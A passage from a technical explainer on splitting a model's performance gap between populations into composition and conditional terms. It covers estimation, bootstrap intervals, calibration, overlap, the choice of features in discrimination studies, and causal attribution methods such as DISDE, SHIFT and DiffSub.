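Here k is a constant, w_B′(x) is the rate at which the weight changes with the membership probability, and D is the average of t w_B(x). The first term inside the braces is the error that would remain if the weights were known. The second comes from estimating π, and the third from estimating the membership probabilities. An analyst can estimate every quantity in ψ, and the standard deviation of ψ divided by √n is a standard error for θ. Cai and colleagues also give a heuristic argument that no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples without extra assumptions.

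The classifier's error can shrink more slowly than this, as long as it shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). Halving it may then take almost sixteen times as many cases, whereas halving the error of a simple average takes four times as many. This rate is enough because ψ already includes the direct effect of the classifier's errors, and what remains depends on their square. The square shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate at which ordinary sampling error shrinks.

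The proof uses a classifier based on kernel smoothing, which estimates e(x) as the share of cases near x that come from B. Widening the neighborhood makes the estimated probabilities less noisy but blurs real differences between feature values. The best width for predicting one person's group balances these two errors. DISDE averages over many people, which cancels much of the noise but not the blurring. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend mild undersmoothing, letting the classifier follow the data somewhat more closely than is best for prediction.

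This is hard because standard software tunes a classifier for prediction, and Cai and colleagues know of no reliable automatic way to choose the right amount of smoothing. *Nonparametric inverse probability weighted estimators based on the highly adaptive lasso* (2020) shows that undersmoothing one flexible regression method makes inverse-probability estimates efficient in large samples, but calls undersmoothing enough without overfitting a significant challenge. *Revisiting the propensity score's central role* (2022) connects undersmoothing to balance, meaning how closely the features of the weighted groups agree. An analyst can therefore use balance as a guide. If the weighted groups still differ in some feature, the classifier may be too smooth in that feature.

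The theorem also requires e(x) to stay some fixed distance away from 0 and 1 everywhere. Example 2 violates this condition because only one group has members at levels 1 and 4. The weights remain bounded there, so the condition may be stronger than necessary, but the proof does not cover groups with partly separate supports, which are the main reason for using S.

### Bootstrap intervals

Most analysts would rather resample than calculate ψ. In the half-sample bootstrap, the analyst repeatedly draws half of the cases without replacement, runs the whole procedure on each half, and measures how much the results vary. Cai and colleagues show that this gives valid intervals under the conditions of their theorem. The ordinary bootstrap draws as many cases as the original sample has, with replacement. Cai and colleagues only conjecture that it is valid, but they recommend it for routine use because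 it is simple and each resample is larger. The table compares the standard errors, in percentage points, for the employment model that they trained in West Virginia and tested in Maryland.

| Term | Estimate | Ordinary bootstrap | Half-sample bootstrap | Formula based on ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-to-S | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Conditional | 6.29 | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| S-to-B | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

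The conditional term is more than five standard errors from zero by every method. The S-to-B term is 2.0 standard errors from zero with the ordinary bootstrap and 1.6 with the formula, so an analyst could report it as a real effect with one method but not the other. Cai and colleagues give standard errors for nine terms from three census experiments, and all nine are larger with the formula than with the ordinary bootstrap. The ordinary bootstrap, which is the recommended method, may therefore slightly understate the uncertainty, and a term about two standard errors from zero is weak evidence of a real effect.

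An interval also depends on what the analyst repeats in each resample. In the census experiments, Cai and colleagues refitted both the employment model and the group classifier each time, so the intervals include the variation from training the model. For the satellite images, they kept the model fixed and refitted only the classifier, which suits a developer diagnosing one particular model.

For overlap weights with a logistic classifier, statisticians have derived a variance formula that accounts for the error in the estimated probabilities. According to Lu and colleagues, the formula can perform about as well as the bootstrap even in small samples.

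### Why the data need splitting

If A is the population that a model was trained on, the model usually does better on its own training cases than on new cases from A. Using those cases to calculate A's mean would make the gap too large, because it would include overfitting as well as the shift. Cai and colleagues therefore trained the employment model on 80% of the West Virginia data and used only the other 20% in the decomposition. (A developer who keeps adjusting the model after looking at the same test data can bring the problem back, though Cai and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in most reasonable uses.)

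The group classifier needs the same care, because a flexible classifier can memorize its training cases. Its output for those cases is then close to 0 for almost every member of A and close to 1 for almost every member of B. The groups seem to have nothing in common, and the few cases that the classifier did not memorize get most of the weight. Karim (2026), in *Three Routes to One Answer*, gives this as a reason why extreme probabilities do not prove that two groups lack overlap.

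Cross-fitting avoids the problem without wasting data. The analyst divides the cases into K parts, or folds, and estimates the probabilities for each fold with a classifier trained on the other K − 1 folds. Cai and colleagues used three folds for the census data. When combining cross-fitting with the ordinary bootstrap, an analyst should keep all copies of a resampled case in the same fold. Otherwise, the classifier will be applied to cases it was trained on.

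The random division into folds adds some noise. Karim compared six related estimates of how much weight people gain when they quit smoking. The estimates typically spanned 0.15 kg with a single division, and 0.07 kg when Karim repeated the division and combined the results.

### Miscalibrated probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) gives the example that 80% of the people with an estimated probability of 0.8 should belong to the treated group. Cross-fitting does not guarantee this, because a classifier can be overconfident about new cases too.

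An overconfident classifier can reverse the sign of the conditional term in Example 2. Suppose the groups are equally large and the classifier outputs 0.1 at level 2 and 0.9 at level 3, where the correct values are 1/3 and 2/3. After weighting, group A is 18% level 2 and 82% level 3, and group B is the reverse. Their error rates are 0.182 and 0.168, so the conditional term comes out as −0.014 instead of 0.05.

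The error in the estimate comes from the difference in features that remains after weighting. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Propensity score weighting for covariate adjustment in randomized clinical trials*, show that when outcomes depend linearly on the features and the outcome difference between the groups is the same at every feature value, the estimated difference equals the true difference, plus the remaining feature difference multiplied by the slope, plus noise. Here B's average level is 0.64 below A's after weighting, and the error rate rises by 0.10 per level, so the estimate shifts by −0.064.

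Cai and colleagues suggest checking whether the average of ê(x) over all cases is close to π. The overconfident classifier passes this check, because the errors at levels 2 and 3 cancel and the average is exactly 0.5. A calibration plot would show the overconfidence. To draw one, the analyst sorts the cases into bands by ê(x) and compares the average ê(x) in each band with the share of cases that come from B.

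Analysts can also correct the probabilities after training. Platt scaling passes them through a fitted S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression through a fitted step function that never decreases. Either could move 0.1 and 0.9 back toward 1/3 and 2/3. *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (Klaassen, Rabenseifner and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which calibration made estimates based on inverse-probability weights less variable and helped flexible methods such as gradient boosting. It did no harm where the uncalibrated estimates were already good, if the data were split suitably. Earlier work reviewed in the paper found little gain for logistic regression, and instability in small samples when analysts set aside separate folds for calibration. These results concern weights that can grow without bound, so the gain for DISDE's bounded weights may be smaller.

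A classifier that outputs 0.5 for everybody is perfectly calibrated if the groups are equally large, but it is useless here. It makes all the weights equal, so both composition terms in Example 2 are zero and the whole gap of 0.19 appears as the conditional term. Klaassen and colleagues divide a classifier's squared error into a calibration error and a part that measures how much the true probability still varies among people with the same output, and recalibration removes only the calibration error.

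### Features that reveal the group

If one of the features is the name of the data set, the classifier is always right and S does not exist. Cai and colleagues warn against including such an identifier. A postcode would have the same effect in a comparison of two states. Groups can also become separable when no single feature identifies them.

Two groups can overlap almost completely on every feature and still hardly overlap when many features are combined. Suppose a survey has many independent yes-or-no questions, and on each one 45% of A and 55% of B answer yes. The best possible guess of a person's group is right 55% of the time with one question, about 84% with 100 questions, 99% with 500 and 99.9% with 1,000.

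Analysts often add features to make hidden differences between the groups less likely, but each addition can also make the group easier to predict. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines how this affects strict overlap, which many statistical guarantees assume. Strict overlap means that e(x) lies between some η and 1 − η for everyone. The paper proves that no classifier can then predict the group correctly more than 1 − η of the time, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on new cases shows that η is at most 0.01. It also proves that strict overlap puts a fixed limit on how much all the features together can reveal about the group. As the number of features grows, each one must on average add almost nothing to what the earlier ones revealed.

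For an analyst who trims, the result is

share of cases with e(x) between α and 1 − α ≤ (1 − accuracy of the best classifier) / α

Even the best classifier gets each case that trimming keeps wrong with a probability of at least α, so the share of cases kept is at most the classifier's error rate divided by α. With a cutoff of α = 0.1, trimming keeps at most 10% of the cases if the classifier is 99% accurate, and at most 1% if it is 99.9% accurate.

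DISDE does not trim, but the same problem limits the overlap mass c. For groups of equal size, the definition of c implies that it is between two and four times the error rate of the best classifier. If that classifier is 99% accurate, c is between 0.02 and 0.04. Bounded weights do not help much, because step 5 divides by their total, so a few cases can dominate if all the other weights are tiny. For example, if 990 members of A have a weight of 0.001 and 10 have a weight of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 14.

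Extra features can make the estimate worse even if they add no information about the group beyond what a few other features already contain, and so do not reduce the true overlap. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) simulates a treatment that depends on one hidden variable, with good overlap by construction, and gives the classifier many sparse features that stand in for that variable, as words do in a text. The estimated probabilities become unstable, and some inverse-probability weights become very large.

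*A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a lack of overlap structural if the populations really differ, and random if it comes from a small sample or a badly specified classifier. Testing the classifier on new cases helps to distinguish the two. If the classifier separates the groups in its training data but not in new data, it has overfitted, and a simpler classifier or more data may help. If it also separates them in new data, a better estimate of e(x) will only confirm that the groups share little. In that case, D'Amour and colleagues suggest changing the features instead of discarding cases, by removing information that predicts the group but is not needed for a fair comparison.

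### What a reader should be able to check

Readers of a published split usually can't rerun the classifier, so the analyst has to show that the weights worked. The most direct evidence is a table of the features in both groups before and after weighting. In Example 2, correct weights would make each group half level 2 and half level 3, so the table would have exposed the overconfident classifier immediately.

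Overlap weights from a logistic classifier make the two groups' feature averages agree exactly, so a table of zero differences shows only that the weights were computed correctly. The reader also needs to see the spread of each feature and some combinations of features, such as the share of people who are both old and uninsured. Another test is to train a new classifier on the weighted cases. If it can still distinguish the groups on new cases, the weights have not made them alike.

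Karim asks analysts to plot the estimated probabilities for each group and to state how many fall outside limits chosen in advance. In the data on quitting smoking, the probabilities ranged from 0.044 to 0.759, so none of the 1,566 people fell outside the limits of 0.025 and 0.975. But Karim calls such a plot reassuring rather than conclusive, because a single score can't show that both groups are present in every region of the features.

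A report should give the effective sample size for each group separately, since a large sample from A cannot make up for having only a few usable cases from B. The effective sample size measures only precision. For example, a classifier that outputs 0.5 for everybody gives all cases equal weight, which makes the effective sample size as large as possible but leaves the comparison unadjusted.

The weighted feature table also describes who is in S. For images or text, an analyst can instead show cases drawn at random in proportion to their weights. Reporting which features the classifier relied on most also helps. When Cai and colleagues compared people aged 25 or under with the general population, age was the most important feature, as expected.

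Computing the results under another choice of S takes almost no extra work, because the same estimated probabilities give all the weights. Liu and colleagues review several alternatives and provide software for them, including matching weights, which correspond to the minimum of the two densities when the groups are equally large. If the conditional term changes a lot between choices of S, the difference between the groups probably varies with the features, or the estimate depends heavily on a few cases. Cai and colleagues also tried a formula for S meant to minimize the worst-case variance, but they advise against it because it failed to recover a shift in features that they had built into the data.

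Each term needs its own confidence interval. The three terms always add up to the gap, so overestimating one means underestimating the others combined, and the gap can be estimated precisely even when the terms are not. Readers also need to know the confidence level of the intervals. Cai and colleagues' supplementary plots show one standard error on either side, which covers the true value only about 68% of the time. A 95% interval is almost twice as wide, and neither accounts for bias from a badly calibrated classifier.

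## Which features to condition on, and how to divide the terms among them

A split depends on which features the analyst recorded. In Example 1, the error rate at the high level is 0.20 in A and 0.40 in B, and the conditional term comes entirely from this difference. Suppose that some people at the high level have a trait that nobody recorded. In both groups, the model's error rate is 0.50 for high-level members with the trait and 0.10 for those without it. The trait is present in 25% of A's high-level members and 75% of B's. This reproduces the original error rates:

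A: 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.20

B: 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.40

If nobody at the low level has the trait, recording it gives a table with three rows.

| Features | Share of group A | Share of group B | Error rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.10 |
| High, trait absent | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| High, trait present | 0.075 | 0.525 | 0.50 |

The gap is still 0.18, but the conditional term is now zero with either reference group and on any S. The whole gap comes from composition, because the share of people with the trait is 0.45 larger in B and the trait raises the error rate by 0.40. Without the trait, the conditional term was 0.14, 0.06 or 0.10, depending on where the analyst compared the groups, and those figures were correct for the one feature the analyst had.

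More generally, let z be a hidden feature and r(x, z) the mean outcome of people with x and z, the same in both groups. Let p_A(z|x) be the share of A's members at x who have z, and likewise for B. Then

R_B(x) − R_A(x) = Σ [p_B(z|x) − p_A(z|x)] r(x, z)

where the sum runs over the values of z. A hidden feature therefore adds to the conditional term if it affects the outcome and is more common in one group among people with the same x. In the linear form, Quintero and colleagues note, omitted features change both the intercepts and the slopes. They add that an analyst can omit something without noticing, since a regression on age that leaves out the square of age has in effect omitted a feature. Cai and colleagues tested the effect of a missing feature on census data by withholding education.

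Recording a feature can also make the conditional term larger. At the low level of Example 1, both groups have an error rate of 0.10. Suppose that people with complete records have an error rate of 0.05 in A and 0.08 in B, and people with incomplete records have an error rate of 0.15 in A and 0.18 in B. If half of A's low-level members and 80% of B's have complete records, both averages are 0.10. B's error rate is 0.03 higher in each category, but the averages don't show this until the analyst separates the categories, because a larger share of B's low-level members have complete records.

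### What each added feature costs

Each added feature can reduce the overlap, as it did in the Swiss wage survey, so recording everything has a drawback even though these examples seem to favor it. Adding the trait to Example 1 lowers the overlap mass c from 0.84 to 0.75.

Some features are themselves results of unequal treatment. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, give the example of an employer who rejects every applicant with a criminal record, regardless of race. If the police discriminate, equally qualified applicants of different races will have different records, and the employer will reject them at different rates. An analyst who conditions on criminal records will find a conditional term of zero and count the effect of the policing as composition.

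The hidden trait in Example 1 could be of this kind. Suppose the model predicts illness and the trait is an incomplete medical history, which is more common in B because clinics order fewer tests for B's members. Unequal testing then produces the gap, but the split attributes all 0.18 of it to composition. If the trait were instead an inherited condition that makes illness hard to predict, the table and the split would be the same. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how people came to have the trait.

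Bohren and colleagues define direct discrimination as the effect of group identity on a decision when everything else about the person is unchanged. Systemic discrimination arises indirectly, through discrimination in other decisions. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) defines it as total discrimination minus expected direct discrimination, and notes that it can originate in earlier stages of people's lives or in other spheres. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) estimates both parts for the earnings of Black and white participants in a program. With background characteristics held at the white participants' level, Black participants earned $2,230 a year less. The total difference was $3,740, so about 40% came through the background characteristics. This calculation assumes that the participants had equal earning potential before birth, which no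 data set can confirm.

An experimenter can sometimes observe the accumulation directly. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) describe an "iterated audit", a field experiment designed to measure systemic discrimination. One such experiment showed how racial discrimination can build up over several rounds of hiring.

### The case for and against conditioning on such features

Occupation is the most disputed feature in studies of pay. *The Gender Wage Gap* (Blau and Kahn, 2016) analyzed full-time American workers from 1980 to 2010. Men's lead over women in managerial jobs fell from 12 percentage points in 1981 to 2 in 2011. Blau and Kahn see two plausible reasons. Women gained the schooling and experience to qualify for these jobs, and employers may also have discriminated less in hiring and promotion. To the extent that the first reason holds, occupation measures skill, and leaving it out hides real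 differences in skill between women and men. But occupation also reflects past discrimination to the extent that the second reason holds, and conditioning on it then hides that discrimination.

Blau and Kahn therefore report two splits. One uses education, experience and a few basic controls such as race and region. The other adds occupation, industry and union coverage. By 2010, education and experience together explained little of the gap, because women had overtaken men in schooling and trailed them by only 1.4 years of full-time experience, compared with almost 7 years in 1981. Occupation and industry still accounted for about half of the gap, according to the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, which cites Blau and Kahn. The institute warns that adjusting for them can radically understate how much discrimination lowers women's pay. Blau and Kahn leave marriage and children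 out of both splits because these probably depend on women's decisions about work.

The best argument for conditioning on a feature is that it helps to locate the source of a gap. If women and men in the same job earn the same, changing the pay scale will not close the gap, and employers and policymakers should look at hiring, promotion or schooling instead. The Berkeley study used conditioning this way for admissions. A developer repairing a model has a similar reason to condition, because the choice between reweighting old data and collecting new labels depends on how the two populations differ, regardless of why. A recorded feature can also stand in for an unrecorded one. Blau and Kahn point out that if women are on average more averse to risk and avoid occupations with variable earnings, controlling for occupation partly adjusts for attitudes to risk.

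The argument against adjusting for a feature is that the adjusted figure answers a narrower question than people usually ask, and can excuse an institution that could have done something about the feature. Jackson (2019) discusses this for high blood pressure in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*. Black patients more often arrive with other chronic conditions, partly because they have had worse access to care. A clinic cannot change that history, but it can manage the conditions, and medical guidelines recommend how. Adjusting for the conditions would hide any failure to manage them.

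Jackson does not recommend adjusting for as little as possible. Black patients in the example are typically younger than white patients, and blood pressure is harder to control at older ages, so leaving age out would hide part of an unjust difference. The choice of what to adjust for also depends on the purpose of the comparison. If an outside body ranked clinics by their unadjusted disparities, clinics that serve many patients with several conditions would score worse and might avoid such patients.

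Jackson's proposal is to call a feature "allowable" if differences due to it are fair, and to standardize only over allowable features when measuring a disparity. Treatment decisions, for instance, may depend on blood pressure and diabetes but not on income. This makes the choice of features an explicit judgment about fairness, which people can dispute. It also reduces the overlap problem, because measuring the disparity requires common support only for the allowable features. (Fairness auditors face a related choice when they decide whether to equalize features, true outcomes or model scores.)

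Eurostat (2021) avoids the choice by publishing the gap between men's and women's hourly pay without adjustment, mainly because there is no consensus on which method of adjustment to use.

### Why the conditional term does not measure discrimination

The unexplained part of a gap can overstate or understate discrimination, though economists usually attribute it to discrimination, as Jackson and VanderWeele (2017) note in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*. It isn't a safe lower limit, because hidden differences in skill could explain some of it, or a safe upper limit, because discrimination also affects features such as occupation.

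The conditional term is neither a lower nor an upper limit on unequal treatment. In Example 1, with the inherited condition, the model treats members of both groups identically if they have the same features and trait, but the conditional term is 0.14 when the trait is left out and A is the reference. In the example with incomplete medical histories, unequal testing produces the whole gap of 0.18, but the conditional term is zero when the trait is included. The term can also be too small because a hidden advantage of B can conceal a disadvantage at every finer level, as in the example with complete and incomplete records. All these errors can occur in the same study, and they need not cancel.

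An analyst who wants a bound on unequal treatment has to justify it with assumptions from outside the data. If every relevant hidden feature favors A, and no recorded feature results from unequal treatment, the conditional term overstates the unequal treatment. Such assumptions are sometimes plausible, but the size of the term does not justify the bound without them.

### What a causal reading needs

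Analysts also read the composition term causally, as the amount by which a gap would shrink if the groups had the same features. Giving B the feature distribution of A without changing B's conditional means would shrink the gap by the composition term with B as the reference. In Example 1 that term is 0.12, the effect of moving 40% of B's members from the high level to the low level.

But this is right only if the people who move are typical of B's high level. If everyone who moves gets the low level's error rate of 0.10, the gap shrinks by 0.16 when all of them have the trait. It shrinks by only 0.09 when they include everyone without the trait, because those people already had an error rate of 0.10. The trait is a confounder here because it affects the outcome and may also affect which level a person is at.

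Jackson and VanderWeele set out the requirements using data on Black and white American men in their early forties. The Black men earned about a third less (0.41 on the log scale). Roland Fryer had found that most of this gap disappeared after controlling for scores on an aptitude test taken in youth, which suggests closing the gap in education as a remedy. But children from poorer families have lower scores and may also earn less as adults for other reasons. Jackson and VanderWeele therefore added family income, poverty and mother's schooling, and calculated the effect of several hypothetical interventions.

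| What the intervention equalizes | Gap before | Gap remaining | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood circumstances | −0.41 | −0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores, among men with the same childhood circumstances | −0.30 | −0.11 | 65% |
| Both | −0.41 | −0.11 | 74% |
| Test scores alone | −0.41 | −0.14 | 66% |
| Years of education alone | −0.41 | −0.30 | 27% |

The second row is the usual result of adjusting for a confounder. It starts from a gap of 0.30, because the adjustment has already made the groups' childhood circumstances equal, which no school policy would do. To find the effect of equalizing test scores alone, the analyst has to adjust for childhood circumstances while leaving the difference in them between the groups intact. Let g₀ be the raw gap, g₁ the gap at equal childhood circumstances and g₂ the gap at equal circumstances and scores. Let k be the share of the effect of childhood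 circumstances on wages that does not pass through test scores. In the linear case with a single measure of circumstances,

gap remaining = g₂ + k (g₀ − g₁)

If childhood circumstances affect wages only through test scores, k is 0, and equalizing scores does as much as equalizing both scores and circumstances. If they do not affect wages through scores, k is 1, and their entire contribution remains after scores are equalized.

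The calculation assumes that no unmeasured feature affects both test scores and wages among men of the same race, age and childhood circumstances. Interventions on childhood circumstances need a similar assumption. A standard Oaxaca-Blinder split gives the same answers if the analyst adjusts for all confounders, and if neither race nor an earlier target of intervention affects the confounders of later targets. Jackson and VanderWeele call causal readings of the split "highly questionable" when the analyst has not dealt with confounding. They try to estimate how much changing other things would reduce the gap, not the effect of race itself.

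Their own estimates are uncertain, partly because they had no data on parents' occupations. The remaining gap of −0.14 after equalizing test scores has a standard error of 0.10, so the true reduction could be anywhere from modest to complete. The result also depends heavily on the exact feature used. Test scores and years of education both measure schooling, but equalizing one reduces the gap more than twice as much as equalizing the other.

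### Dividing a gap among causal mechanisms

If composition accounts for most of a gap, a developer will want to know which features are responsible. The linear form already has a separate product for each feature, but in other models a feature's contribution can depend on which others have already changed.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, handle this with the Shapley value. Their method takes a model, labeled cases from both populations, and a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph breaks the data into mechanisms, one for each variable: the distribution of that variable given its direct causes. For any set C of mechanisms, let

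v(C) = mean loss if the mechanisms in C come from B and the rest from A − mean loss in A

A mechanism's contribution is the increase in v when it joins the set, averaged over all orders in which the mechanisms can be added. The contributions add up to the gap, and a mechanism that is the same in both populations contributes zero. Swapping A and B only reverses the signs, so the analyst does not have to choose a reference group.

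Suppose that in Example 1 the level affects the trait and both affect the model's errors. The error rate given both is the same in A and B, so it contributes nothing to the gap. Changing the level first raises the mean error rate from 0.13 to 0.17, and then changing the trait raises it to 0.31. Changing the trait first raises it from 0.13 to 0.19, and then changing the level raises it to 0.31. The level's contribution is the average of 0.04 and 0.12, which is 0.08, and the trait's is the average of 0.14 and 0.06, which is 0.10.

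If the arrow instead runs from the trait to the level, the mechanisms are the share of people with the trait and the level given the trait. People without the trait have an error rate of 0.10 at either level, so the whole 0.18 is now attributed to the trait and none to the level. The data are identical in both cases. Zhang and colleagues construct a similar pair of cases. The features cause the label in one and the label causes the features in the other, but the model's performance changes by the same amount in both. In general, the direction cannot be determined from the data, so they require the graph as an input.

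The method estimates v(C) by reweighting the cases from A. The weight for one mechanism is the odds of coming from B given the variable and its causes, divided by the odds given the causes alone. Two classifiers that predict the group estimate these odds, and the weight for several mechanisms is the product of their individual weights. The method requires a correct graph with every variable observed and mechanisms that can change independently. Each mechanism's support in B must also lie within its support in A, which rules out cases like Example 2.

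Zhang and colleagues removed some older patients from intensive-care data from the American Midwest, to create a shift that the method should find. They then trained a model on the remaining data to predict death and applied it to 250 patients in the South. The model's Brier score, a squared error for predicted probabilities, was 0.0366 worse in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%. The test confirms that the method detects a large shift in age and that acting on the result helps. It does not verify the 29.5% figure, because nobody knows the correct share in real patient data.

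### Dividing the terms without a causal graph

Few developers can draw a complete causal graph for dozens of variables. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) only require developers to divide the features into baseline variables, such as age and sex, and the rest. They first split the gap with A as the reference, and divide the composition term into one part for the baseline variables and another for the other features given the baseline. Then they rank the individual non-baseline features by how much they contribute to that second part and to the conditional term.

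For the conditional term, let Δ(x) = R_B(x) − R_A(x), and let Δ_s(x) be the difference that would arise if only the features in a set s had changed their relation to the label. The value of the set is

v(s) = 1 − average of [Δ_s(x) − Δ(x)]² / average of Δ(x)²

with both averages over B. This is the share of the variation in Δ(x) that the limited change reproduces, and the Shapley value then divides it among the features. The shares are not percentages of the conditional term. If Δ(x) is 0.10 for half of B and −0.10 for the other half, the conditional term is zero, but a feature that separates the halves could explain all of the variation.

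Feng and colleagues prefer this measure because it checks whether a hypothetical change fits the data. In one simulation, only the first of two features shifted directly, and the second changed because it depended on the first. Their method ranked the first feature higher, while three simpler methods ranked the second higher. The method must assume a form for each limited change. It also requires enough data from A wherever B has members, and enough labeled cases from B.

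Their main example is a model that predicts whether patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for general patients and 53% for heart-failure patients, with 3,750 cases in each group. Most of the drop came from differences in the groups' composition. Nearly every feature had a different average in the two groups, so comparing averages did little to explain the drop. The method gave most of the weight to two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxic substances and the other to mental illness or substance use in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible, since over 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. The confidence intervals were too wide to rank the two diagnoses.

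*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) also uses no graph, but it explains a change in a model's average prediction, not in its error. When the outcome is the prediction itself, people with the same features always have the same outcome, so the conditional term is zero and only the composition term needs dividing. The method divides it among the proportions of cases that go each way at each branch of a decision tree. If the model is not a single tree, an additional term measures what the tree leaves unexplained. In data on breast tumors, a forest of 100 trees predicted malignancy 25.3 percentage points less often for later cases than for those from January 1989. With the best tree, the method left 0.4% of this change unexplained and attributed most of the rest to one factor, the growing share of tumors with a low score for one feature of their cell nuclei. With another tree from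 the same forest, it left 31.2% unexplained, so the division depends on which tree the analyst selects.

### Testing whether a subgroup is worse off

An average can hide the people for whom a model fails most. SHIFT, the method that *Who experiences large model decay and why?* introduces, tests for such people instead of estimating a contribution for each feature. The analyst supplies labeled cases from both populations and chooses in advance the smallest subgroup that matters and the largest acceptable loss of performance, τ. SHIFT then applies the two-term split, with A as the reference, within subgroups. For the conditional term, the null hypothesis is that in every sufficiently large subgroup G

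average of R_B(x) − R_A(x) over B's members in G ≤ τ

A second test does the same for the composition term. It uses one part of the data to find the most suspicious subgroup and the other part to test that subgroup, so the search itself does not create false alarms.

If either test rejects, SHIFT searches for small sets of variables whose shift would explain the change in every subgroup to within τ, and lists the sets that the data do not reject. Failing to reject a set is weaker evidence than rejecting it, because a small sample may not be enough to reject a wrong explanation. The method needs no causal graph, but it can test only the forms of shift that the analyst specifies. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each population, it detected a harmful conditional shift in a subgroup only 56% of the time, although the two competing tests did worse.

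One application used a model trained in Nebraska to predict public health insurance. In Louisiana its accuracy was 13.7% lower on average, but 19.4% lower in a subgroup that made up about half of the Louisiana data. According to the tests, a shift in demographic variables could explain the losses. Feng and colleagues studied insurance in the same two states and ranked income as the most important contributor to the conditional term. The results need not conflict, because they treated age, sex and race as baseline variables, so these could not appear in their ranking.

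The most useful result came from a hospital readmission model that was moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the second hospital's patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits for both the composition and the conditional term. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this variable from their records differently. After they corrected it, the test no longer detected a harmful composition shift, so it would have been wrong to read the original composition term as a difference between the patients.

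### Searching for the people whose outcomes differ most

Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, search for a readable rule, such as an age range combined with a diagnosis, that picks out people whose outcomes differ strongly between the groups. Their method, DiffSub, takes features, group membership and an outcome, and looks for the subgroup that maximizes

(size)^γ × difference − λ × dependence

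Size is the geometric mean of the subgroup's shares of A and B, so a subgroup that exists in only one group scores zero. Difference measures how far apart the two outcome distributions are. Dependence measures how much outcomes within the subgroup still vary with the features. The analyst sets γ and λ.

The last term replaces reweighting. If the outcome does not depend on the features within a subgroup, a different mix of features cannot produce a difference in outcomes there, so the subgroup's whole gap is conditional. In a benchmark with known treatment effects, removing this term raised the error of the estimated effects from 1.73 to 3.77.

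Xu and Vreeken show that the difference in such a subgroup can have a causal meaning. For demographic groups, it is the effect of changing group membership while holding the features fixed. This interpretation requires members of both groups at every feature value, no unobserved confounders, and zero dependence, which a real subgroup will only approximate. The effect excludes any influence of group membership that works through the features, such as unequal treatment that shaped them.

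One application treated the errors of two models trained on the same census data as the two groups. DiffSub found that among people without a doctorate who had capital gains between $2,609 and $95,725, logistic regression was wrong 20% of the time and gradient boosting 3%. Two thirds of these people had high incomes, compared with a quarter of the population.

Any search for the largest difference tends to find one that is partly due to chance. SHIFT guards against this by testing on separate data. Xu and Vreeken advise treating the subgroups that DiffSub finds as hypotheses to confirm with other data or with people who know the field.

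## What the split has found when models move to new populations

Prediction models often do worse on a new population. Hundreds of American hospitals use a sepsis-warning model from the software company Epic, and outside researchers found that it performed substantially worse in practice than the company had claimed. In the studies below, group A is again the training population, group B is the new one, and the outcome is usually the model's error.

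### Three census models and three repairs

When Cai and colleagues first published DISDE in 2023, they tested it on shifts whose cause they already knew. Three of their models use 2018 American census data to predict whether a person has a job.

To create a conditional shift, the test from West Virginia to Maryland left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. One of the other two models was trained only on people aged 25 or under, and the other on a sample of all ages that overrepresented them. Most people in that age group are still in school and therefore easy to predict. For both models, group B was the general population.

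| Training sample | A-to-S, in points | Conditional, in points | S-to-B, in points | Repair | Accuracy in B before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61%, 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages | 66%, 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the existing data | 69%, 80% |

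The split correctly identified the kind of shift each time, and each repair follows the rule given earlier for its term. For the conditional shift, adding one column to the West Virginia data can cost less than running a new survey in Maryland. Of the two age-biased samples, only the one in the third row included older people who could be reweighted.

The third case fits the rule less well than the other two. Its S-to-B term is more than twice its A-to-S term, so a developer who acted on the largest term would have collected new data. Cai and colleagues chose reweighting because the A-to-S term was larger than in the second experiment, but a developer normally has only one training sample and so can't make that comparison. The effective sample size of the reweighted training data would show more directly whether the sample contains enough older people.

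The terms also do not predict how much a repair will gain. The second model lost 17.4 points in the move and its repair gained 7, while the third lost 7.5 points and its repair gained 11. The split describes the old model's errors, and a new model can differ in other ways. Education, for example, helps predict employment in both states. Cai and colleagues report that the new model also performs well in West Virginia, so some of the 9-point gain in Maryland may come from a better model rather than from removing the shift. They give no figure for West Virginia.

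### A method that exchanged one term for another

The fourth experiment examines earlier attempts to handle distribution shift in satellite images, where the task is to recognize how land or buildings are used. The training images date from before 2013, and the new ones date from 2016 or later and have a different mix of world regions. Earlier researchers had found that methods designed for such shifts did not do meaningfully better than ordinary training.

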